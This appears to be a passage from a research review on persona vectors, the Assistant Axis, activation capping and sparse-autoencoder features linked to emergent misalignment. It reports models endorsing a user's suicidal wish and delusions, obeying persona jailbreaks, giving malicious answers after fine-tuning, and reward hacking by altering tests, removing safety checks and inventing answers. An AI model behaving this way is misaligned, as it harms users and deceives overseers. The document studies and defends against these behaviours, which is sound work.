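Each vector raised scores on kinds of text other than the one it was built from, although the gain of 3.7 was not statistically significant. On conversations, the vector built from conversations had the smallest effect of the three. Scores had standard deviations of 18 to 35 points across replies, so these averages probably combine many harmless replies with a few very evil ones.

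The three vectors have similar effects, but every pair has a cosine similarity below 0.5, and they bring out different kinds of evil. All three often produce harm as a means to an end. The description vector produces more attacks on people who hurt the character's pride, while the conversation vector produces more harm in the name of an ideal and hardly any sadism. An evil vector is therefore an average of the evil replies the model happened to write, which vary with the prompts.

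*PERSONA* also varied which model writes the opposing instructions. The vectors remained effective in LLaMA-3-8B even when small open models wrote the instructions, which is useful for anyone who can't afford a leading commercial model. The vectors may still have differed depending on the writing model, since the OLMo results show that quite different directions can steer towards the same trait.

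Changing the judge makes less difference to the vector than to the measured effect of steering. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new vector for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one. But when they tested the conversation vector on conversations, the average evil score was about 20 when GPT-4.1-mini did the filtering and scoring, and 48 when DeepSeek did both. The choice of judge also changed which vector seemed to work best on average. Effect sizes from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, even if the underlying directions are nearly identical.

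Human raters agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, 91% of the time about which of two texts showed more of a trait. This comparison was also easier than the result suggests, because it only used pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. The filter's cutoff is 50, and the comparison provides little evidence about whether people would agree with the judge on replies near that score.

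Using the same judge throughout is also somewhat circular. If the judge wrongly rates melodrama as evil, melodramatic replies will pass the filter, the vector will point towards melodrama, and the judge will score the steered replies as evil.

### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies extract vectors for a few traits that researchers expect the method to work on. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi applied the method to 53 traits in two open chat models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They chose traits that matter in therapy, in primary teaching and in agentic work, where a model carries out tasks by itself, along with general traits such as evil, sarcasm and optimism.

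Each trait was tested with 40 questions written for it, and the replies were scored from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at five strengths and at least five layers. The baseline is the score without steering, and the gain is the increase over the baseline at the highest strength, averaged over the layers. A trait is natural if the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10. It is steerable if the baseline is below 70, the gain is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with steering strength in at least one layer. It is intractable if the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or if the procedure produces no usable vector.

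| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, without evil |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits are mostly those that developers want. All nine agentic traits, such as resourcefulness, are natural in both models. A clinical psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the therapy traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. The largest gains from steering were mostly in exaggerated or unwelcome traits. Steering raised the score for hyperbole by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, and raised the scores for impoliteness and hallucination by about 40 points in Qwen3-8B.

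Zeng and colleagues take this to mean that steering mainly brings out behavior that departs from what training encouraged. This result is partly due to the scoring scale. A trait with a baseline of 92 can't gain more than 8 points, so it can't count as steerable under these rules, however clearly the model represents it. Steering away from a natural trait would be a better test because the score has room to fall, but the team did not do this systematically.

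The labels hide some other differences. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points, yet humour still counts as natural because its baseline was high and its gain was below 10. If steering adds 40 points at one of five layers and nothing at the others, the average gain is 8 and the trait counts as intractable, even though the vector works at one layer. Moving the cutoff for the gain from 10 to 5 or 15 changes the labels of up to ten traits in each model, so the pattern across groups is more reliable than the label for any one trait.

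Steering strength also varied slightly between traits, because the team multiplied each raw difference of means by up to 2.5 without first scaling the vectors to equal length. If the two instructions produce similar replies, the difference vector is short and steers the model weakly, which could lower the gain even when the direction is right.

The audit also has no random or shuffled vectors for comparison. This matters most for a trait like hallucination, since almost any disturbance could make a model state more falsehoods. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own replies in half of the audit. Its scores followed the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards its own writing. Scores for individual prompts, which would allow error estimates, exist for only 22 of the 53 traits.

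To test whether the vectors work independently, the team steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 of the 171 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened considerably in 40. All of those 40 pairs combined two steerable traits. Adding two vectors at full strength changes the model's activations more than adding one, so some of these pairs might have worked with smaller coefficients.

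### When refusal leaves nothing to average

The table for gpt-oss-20b leaves out evil because the model refused to play the part whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. Without any evil replies, there were no activations to average and compare, so the procedure couldn't compute a direction. This failure doesn't show that the model lacks a direction for evil.

Zeng and colleagues call the trait intractable, but they also use that label for vectors that researchers extracted and found ineffective. An ineffective vector is weak evidence that the model has no such direction, while an empty set is no evidence either way. The earliest OLMo snapshots produced empty sets for a different reason, because they couldn't yet write coherent text. In both cases, the procedure depends on what the model can and will write before it can measure anything about the model's activations.

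The original gpt-oss-20b wouldn't produce the evil examples needed to find a direction, so the team obtained one from a related fine-tuned model that did. Adding this direction to the original model raised its evil scores considerably, although it still refused some requests after starting to reason about them. This result is compatible with the evidence that models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. It doesn't establish that gpt-oss-20b ordinarily uses this direction, because different directions can have the same effect on behaviour.

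When a model refuses most of the time, few replies are left to average. If only five of 100 evil replies pass the filter, the vector may represent mild rudeness, or the topics of those five questions, instead of evil in general.

Wu and Henriksson did build an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b, using the usual cutoff of 50 and an instruction that also contained the word "evil". They don't report how many replies passed the cutoff, so it is hard to tell whether their instructions avoided the refusals or the vector was built from a few replies that weren't refusals.

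The vector was tested on schoolwork, and the replies were not scored for evil. Steering towards evil lowered the quality of the model's answers by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a vector that merely disrupts the model could also do that. Steering away from evil made the model grade more leniently, by 0.23 on the same scale. This second result fits a vector for evil better, but a vector for general harshness could explain it equally well.

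Having the model read a neutral reply under opposing instructions would avoid the empty set, because the model never has to write anything evil. But refusal might still affect the vector. An instruction to be evil could put the model in a state where it is about to refuse, and the difference of means would include that state. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that ordinary persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal. Comparing a new vector with the model's refusal direction would reveal some of this overlap, and reporting how many replies passed the filter would show how much data the vector is based on.

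## Comparing many personas in one activation space

Researchers collect activations for many personas at the same layer and look for the main ways they differ. They do this to study how one trait relates to dozens of others, and where a model's usual helpful manner lies among all the characters it could play. A persona vector doesn't show either of these because it only contrasts one trait with its opposite.

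### Axes and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. PCA first subtracts the set's average from each activation. The first principal component is the direction along which the centered activations are most spread out, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. In the toy case below, four roles have an average activation of (4, 2).

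| Role | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | (7, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Reviewer | (7, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Ghost | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Bard | (1, 1) | (−3, −1) |

In the last column, the squares of the first numbers add up to 36, and the squares of the second numbers add up to 4. The first component is therefore (1, 0), which accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variance.

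PCA uses no labels, so a researcher has to notice that the analyst and the reviewer are at one end and the ghost and the bard at the other, and then name the axis. "Professional versus fantastical" would fit these four roles, but so would "plain versus poetic language".

Measures of cluster separation do use labels. For the silhouette score, a researcher takes each activation's average distance to its own group, a, and to the other group, b:

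s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. The overall score is the average over all activations, and a value near 0 means the groups overlap. A simpler measure is the distance between the centres of the two groups, but it depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten makes this distance ten times larger but leaves the silhouette score unchanged.

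### Fourteen personas in three models

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) looks for 14 personas in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Five are personality traits such as agreeableness, five are ethical theories, and four are political positions: conservatism, liberalism, opposition to immigration, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. Each persona has 300 statements that someone with that persona would agree with and 300 that don't match it. A language model wrote and labelled the statements, and the researchers kept only those with a label confidence of at least 0.85.

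The three models read these statements but didn't respond in character. The team recorded the activation at the last token of each statement, so the results are about how a model represents a viewpoint in a text it reads. A model may represent a character differently when it is playing that character.

At each layer, the team applied PCA to the matching and non-matching statements together and measured how far apart the two groups were. The distance between their centres was largest in layers 20 to 31 of 32, so the team concludes that personas differ strongly only in the final third of the layers. Their full results for two of the personas show how much this conclusion depends on the measure.

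| Model and persona | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 27.6 |
| Llama, liberalism | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 26.8 |
| Mistral, agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Mistral, liberalism | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 4.8 |

In Mistral, the distance rises between these layers for all 14 personas, but the silhouette score falls. Both measures rise in Llama, but for agreeableness the distance grows almost 70-fold while the silhouette score grows by a little over half. The residual stream tends to grow in magnitude as layers add to it, which probably explains much of the increase in distance. Llama's silhouette scores are already between 0.50 and 0.69 at layer 1, so the separation isn't confined to the final third. At such an early layer, the last token's activation can reflect little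 of the statement's meaning, and the groups may differ in something as simple as their final word or punctuation mark.

Granite's results are harder to interpret. At layer 31, the distance is between 16 and 19 for nine personas and in the thousands for the other five. A few extreme activations could produce the larger distances.

A second method, Deep Scan, provides better evidence for the later layers. It looks for which of the 4,096 positions in these models' activations distinguish a persona. For each position, the researchers record the values that non-matching statements produce, then calculate how unusual a new statement's value is. For example, if only 3 of 300 non-matching statements have a higher value than the new statement, its p-value is 0.01. The algorithm alternates between choosing the statements with the most unusual values and choosing the positions where those values occur,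 until both sets stop changing.

At Llama's last layer, 99.7% of the statements that Deep Scan selected for agreeableness matched the persona, and Deep Scan found 99.8% of all matching statements. At layer 1, these figures were 51% and 25%. The contrast was similar for conscientiousness and openness. Information about these traits is evidently easier to pick out at the last layer than at layer 1, although comparing only two layers can't show where in between the change happens.

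### Do the ethical views really overlap?

Cintas and colleagues then compared the positions that Deep Scan had selected for different personas at Llama's last layer.

| Topic | Positions shared by every persona | Positions unique to one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (5 personas) | 719 | 15 to 57 |
| Politics (4 personas) | 386 | 84 to 227 |
| Personality (5 personas) | 312 | 62 to 209 |

They conclude that the model's activations overlap for ethical views such as moral nihilism, which holds that nothing is right or wrong, and utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total happiness they produce. They describe conservatism and liberalism as occupying more distinct regions.

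The counts support a difference between the topics, but other results in the same study complicate the claim about these particular pairs. Among the political personas, Cintas and colleagues found the largest overlap between conservatism and liberalism. They also searched for positions that distinguished each persona from the others in its topic. Of the four personas in these pairs, moral nihilism was the easiest to tell apart on this test, as 96% of the statements selected for it did belong to it. The figure was 93% for utilitarianism, although the method missed half of the utilitarian statements, and only 47% for conservatism and 57% for liberalism.

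The number of shared positions is also a crude measure of similarity. The activations (1, 3) and (3, 1) use the same two positions but point in different directions, so two personas could share every position and still be easy to distinguish.

The larger problem is that the statements differ in topic and wording as well as persona. One statement that matches conservatism is about family values and traditions, while a non-matching one calls for redistributing wealth. A model could separate these by topic without representing conservatism. For agreeableness, a matching statement recommends kindness and a non-matching one describes rudeness, so the two differ in tone.

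The ethics statements are more uniform than the political ones, which cover families, immigration and environmental law. Statements for most of the ethical theories use the same few abstract words. For example, a typical nihilist statement denies that there is an objective standard of right and wrong, and its non-matching counterpart asserts that right and wrong exist. This shared vocabulary could explain why the ethical personas overlap more. Deep Scan also detected topic more reliably than anything else. When the team searched for positions common to a whole topic, at least 88% of the selected statements were correct for each of the three topics.

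Cintas and colleagues acknowledge that their methods find correlations and that statements written by a language model may lack variety. An experimenter could ask every persona the same questions to separate the effect of persona from that of topic.

### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) compared personas in this way on a much larger scale. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each played 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 responses per role. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work. The team also collected responses from the default assistant, using neutral system prompts or none.

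A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The team averaged middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. They dropped any average based on fewer than ten responses, which left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

In PCA on these vectors, 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The team describes persona space as low-dimensional because these numbers are small for hundreds of roles. The averaging helps keep them small by removing most of the variation between individual responses before PCA. In a sample of 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variance in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of each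 response.

In all three models, roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant fall towards one end of the first component, and roles such as bard, ghost and trickster towards the other. The roles' positions on this component correlate above 0.92 between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings such as a swarm or hive to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. The third differs even more between models. Lu and colleagues named the components by inspecting the roles at each end, and they acknowledge that only their interpretation of the first has support from further experiments.

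On the first component, the default assistant lies near one end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine, it lies much nearer the middle. The roles therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also measured this resemblance more directly, with a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the fully played roles

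At the middle layer, this direction has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component in each model. The team recommends the difference of means over PCA because the first principal component in a new model may not relate to the assistant. This happened in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of their models.

Asking every role the same questions controls for the topic of the question but not for the wording of the answer. A bard and a consultant will describe the same dishonest colleague in very different language, and the role vectors average over all of it. The text itself may contribute heavily to these vectors. Recomputing them by feeding the chat model's responses to Gemma's base model, which has had no training as an assistant, gave vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals for every role.

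Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the axes of persona space exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. They may well be right, but the base model was only reading the responses, much as the three models in the 2025 study read statements. If a model that isn't playing a role produces almost the same vector as one that is, the vector must largely reflect the kind of text the model is reading.

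Steering provides evidence that the axis represents more than style. The team chose 50 roles close to the assistant and asked the models questions such as "What is your name?" When Qwen was told to act as a debugger, it gave its own name. When it was also steered away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma tended to write mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

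The axis also affects base models. Steering them towards the assistant made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. The assistant in a chat model may therefore inherit traits from helpful human characters in the pretraining text.

### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the assistant's region without instructions to play a role. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in which another language model played the user, with a backstory and a topic. They ran 100 conversations each on coding, writing, therapy-like support, and the philosophy of AI. They then averaged the activations for each turn and projected them onto the Assistant Axis.

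The models stayed close to the assistant persona throughout the coding conversations but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. The team calls this change persona drift. It happened in all three models, whichever of three different models played the user. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, and Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations.

The model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. A statistical model based only on the meaning of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the models near the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that a model describe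 its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away from it.

A model can also return to its assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the assistant's normal range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had complied with the earlier unethical requests.

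Part of the measured drift may come from subject matter. A considerate reply to a grieving person uses different language from a reply about code, and that difference alone could produce a low projection. Comparing good and bad replies to the same emotional messages would show how much of the drift comes from the model's character.

In one of the team's case studies, a user told Qwen that it was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged at first, but later assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality and praised them as a pioneer. In another, Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed simulated user and then endorsed the user's suicidal wish. The projections were low or falling as these replies appeared. The team set up the conversations to provoke such behaviour, so they don't measure how often it happens.

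### Position on the axis and harmful answers

A separate experiment tested whether a low projection predicts harmful behaviour later in the conversation. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the projection of the model's reply to each. They then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and measured the share of harmful answers.

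The further a reply was from the assistant, the more often harmful answers followed, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. A linear relationship therefore accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The 2,750 openings are not fully independent, since each role supplied ten of them.

The relationship between projection and harmful answers is asymmetric, which a single correlation doesn't show. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful answers, but far from it, the number of harmful answers varied widely by role. A high projection is therefore fairly good evidence that a harmful answer won't follow, but a low projection is not enough to tell whether one will.

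The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant in activation space, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. This could happen if, for example, the first number in an activation tracked resemblance to the assistant and the second tracked benevolence.

| Character | Activation | Projection onto (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Angel | (−2, 3) | −2 |
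| Demon | (−2, −3) | −2 |

The projection ignores the second number, the only one that distinguishes the angel from the demon. This is a likely result of how the team built the axis, by subtracting the average role from the assistant. In this example, the angel's benevolence and the demon's malice cancel out, so the average is (−2, 0) and subtracting it from the assistant gives (5, 0). The 275 real roles also mix kind characters with cruel ones, though they won't cancel so neatly. Measuring activations along a persona vector for evil as well might separate the angel from the demon.

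The result also comes from prompts that explicitly assign a role, such as a demon. The experiment doesn't measure how readily a model would answer a question about ransomware if it had drifted while comforting someone, without any such instruction.

### Activation capping

If distance from the assistant makes harmful behaviour possible, preventing a model from moving too far away might reduce it. Steering towards the assistant does this, but changes every activation, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum for the projection, a method they call activation capping:

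h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the floor on that projection. Suppose the floor is 1.0. If the projection is 0.4, the difference is −0.6, which is below 0, so the formula subtracts −0.6 times v and raises the projection to 1.0. If the projection is 1.7, the difference is 0.7. The smaller of 0.7 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change.

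| Projection before | After steering by 0.6 | After ablation | After capping at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.7 |

The team found that capping a single layer had little useful effect. After trying different ranges of layers and different floors, they chose layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in the responses they had used to map persona space, which they report is also close to the default assistant's average. If so, many of the default assistant's ordinary activations must fall below the floor, and capping would slightly alter those too.

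The researchers tested the method on 1,100 prompts, each pairing a jailbreak with a harmful question. The jailbreaks tell the model to play someone likely to comply, such as a hacker or an extremist. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% of the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the study. Even with a 60% reduction, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreak prompts would still produce harmful answers.

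The team checked for lost abilities with four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

The team included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken a model's social skills. Overall performance didn't fall, and some settings slightly improved the scores. But they chose the best layers and floor using these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. A fairer test would use new jailbreaks, including some that don't rely on a persona.

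Lu and colleagues also reran their case studies with capping on, using the same user messages. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Capping could degrade responses more in fiction and harmless role-play, where users want the model to leave the assistant persona, and none of the four benchmarks tests these uses.

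## Finding a toxic persona feature by comparing models before and after fine-tuning

To build a persona vector or a map of roles, researchers have to choose which traits or characters to study, which is a drawback when training changes a model unexpectedly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied such a change in GPT-4o without choosing a trait first. They split the model's activations into millions of candidate features and looked for those that became more active after training. The feature with the strongest effect on behaviour responds to morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and the team named it the "toxic persona".

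### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and suggestions to commit crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so it depends on the intent that the examples imply.

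How often the models give misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning data doesn't need to contain code to make a model broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers had this effect. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

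The team measured misalignment by having GPT-4o judge answers to 44 prompts. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the training draws on a representation the model already has. In their written reasoning, the trained models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or a character called AntiGPT.

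### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features, called latents, from a very large set. It has two parts, which *BLOCK-EM* (2026) sets out formally. The encoder converts an activation h into a list of numbers z, one for each latent, none of them below zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction d and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activation:

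h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the reconstruction matches the activation as closely as possible while almost all the numbers in z stay at zero. Suppose there are three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.8, 2.4). The decoder could rebuild it from 1.8 of the first direction and 2.4 of the second, or from 3 of the third alone, which is the sparse solution. This example has three latents for an activation of two numbers, and sparse autoencoders normally have more latents than the activation has numbers.

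This training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out what each latent represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They can also steer the model with a latent's direction.

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It has 2.1 million latents, of which at most 64 are active for any token. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. This assumes that fine-tuning mostly changes how active existing features are, since the autoencoder would have no latent for an entirely new feature.

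### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activity over the tokens, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They did this for nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and ranked the latents by their average increase. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest increase.

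| Selection step | Latents remaining |
|---|---|
| All latents in the autoencoder | 2.1 million |
| Largest increase in activity after fine-tuning | 1,000 |
| Most misalignment when steering at a fixed strength | 40 |
| Most misalignment at the best strength for each latent | 10 |

For the third row, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidate latents at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. For the last row, they tried 15 strengths per latent and kept the highest one that made no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

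The size of the increase does not reliably predict a latent's effect. The final ten latents include latent 573, which rose less than latent 10, but none of the nine that rose more. Most of the useful selection therefore came from steering, which required a way to score the bad behaviour.

Choosing the top ten of 1,000 candidate latents by their misalignment scores also tends to exaggerate their effects. Steering the fine-tuned models away from these latents helps check this, because it reduced misalignment that was already present without steering.

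### The case for a toxic persona

Latent 10 had the strongest effect of the ten. In web text similar to GPT-4o's pretraining data, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. One example is a conversation in which German airmen from the Second World War joke about shooting at houses. Another top example, a news report about an award for the year's most sexist remarks, fits this pattern less clearly. The latent evidently responds to reports of offensive speech as well as to characters who speak offensively. In logs of real chatbot conversations, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users describe as offensive.

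Many jailbreaks are instructions to play a character without rules, while others present a harmful request as, say, historical research. The team tested whether latent 10 responds more to the first kind, using 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They had o3-mini identify the prompts that describe a transgressive persona. The latent's peak activity was higher on a persona jailbreak than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. The second comparison is more informative because both prompts are jailbreaks. Persona jailbreaks may contain cruder language, though, which could explain part of the difference.

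Steering the original GPT-4o towards latent 10 made it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Among the models fine-tuned on synthetic data, the increase in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

Another experiment helps explain why training would activate this latent. The researchers steered the original model towards it and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous health advice, so activating a villain persona makes the wrong advice easier to predict. Wang and colleagues propose that this also activates the villain's other habits, which would make the model harmful on subjects the training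 never covered.

This evidence does not quite justify the word "persona." The team chose it because the latent is consistently active around distinct characters, but a latent for hostile or rule-breaking text in general would have much the same top examples and a similar effect on the loss.

### Sarcasm and different kinds of harm

Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or something close to it. Latent 89 is most active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, such as spoof exercise instructions to crash to the mat. In chat logs, latents 31, 55 and 89 are most active when a user asks for sarcastic replies. The sarcasm latents point in more similar directions than random latents do, but they aren't duplicates. Steering with different latents produces different kinds of misbehaviour.

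| Latent | Most active on | Effect of steering towards it | More active after training on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, toxic persona | Toxic speech by dubious characters | More illegal recommendations, but no more factual errors | All the synthetic bad datasets |
| 31, sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks | More factual errors | Obviously wrong advice |
| 55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fictional characters | More satirical or absurd answers | Obviously wrong advice |
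| 249, understatement | Events that a narrator plays down | Some misalignment | Subtly wrong advice |

These differences partly match how the fine-tuned models behaved. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active latent 55 and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The code-trained model was more likely to talk about wanting control or violating privacy, while the advice-trained models more often gave harmful advice. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent, so the toxic persona is at most one of several contributors.

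A single misalignment score does not show this variety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviours separately in eight open-weight models and finds that susceptibility spans almost the full range of its scale. All eight models also became less coherent after the training. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, and such a loss can change a model's scores even if its character stays the same.

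### The latent as an early warning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75% for insecure code. In both cases, the activation of latent 10 had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

The other early warning came from reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding problems, such as changing the tests that check the code. This model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. Latent 10 was still more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

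On other tests, the cheating model more often claimed to have answers that it could get only with tools it didn't have, removed safety checks when they got in the way of a goal, and invented facts about events after its training data ended. Latent 10 was therefore a sign of real problems that the standard prompts had missed. Steering towards it increased the removal of safety checks and the invention of facts, but not the false claims to have answers. To find a latent that increased those claims, the team had to repeat the before-and-after comparison on the cheating model. The latent they found is active when one character deceives another.

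These results are encouraging, but they come from a small number of models. The researchers also knew which datasets were bad, and they didn't test a preset alarm threshold on new training runs. To use the latent as an alarm, a developer would need to know how often it rises by a similar amount after harmless training.

A model can also give bad answers while latent 10 is barely active. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written code and answers made it both incoherent and somewhat misaligned, whether or not the examples contained errors. Latent 10 showed little activity, so a monitor that tracked only this latent would miss the misalignment. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the misaligned answers were milder and often nearly incoherent.

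Latent 10 may also help detect effects of the insecure-code training that remain after further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after the health advice, the latent's activation stayed above its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

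*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that misalignment vanished after a few good examples, but traced this largely to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Reply length might therefore also have contributed to GPT-4o's quick recovery.

### What made this case easy

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had several advantages. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a judge model could detect it easily, and Betley's team had supplied prompts that bring it out. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the toxic persona was likely to be among the most prominent changes. Longer training could alter a model's representations so much that an autoencoder trained on the base model no longer describes them well. Wang's team suggests that such cases may need crosscoders,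 which learn a shared set of features from two models at once.

The team also tried the first step without the test prompts, ranking latents by how much their activity increased on examples from the fine-tuning data. Latent 10 came 58th, and latents 31, 55 and 89 came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the top examples for the first 100 of the 2.1 million latents would come across all four. But the other six of the final ten ranked 316th or lower, and two weren't in the top 1,000. The auditor would also have to decide which of the 100 mattered, and couldn't use steering to do this without some behaviour to measure.

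### Replications in open models

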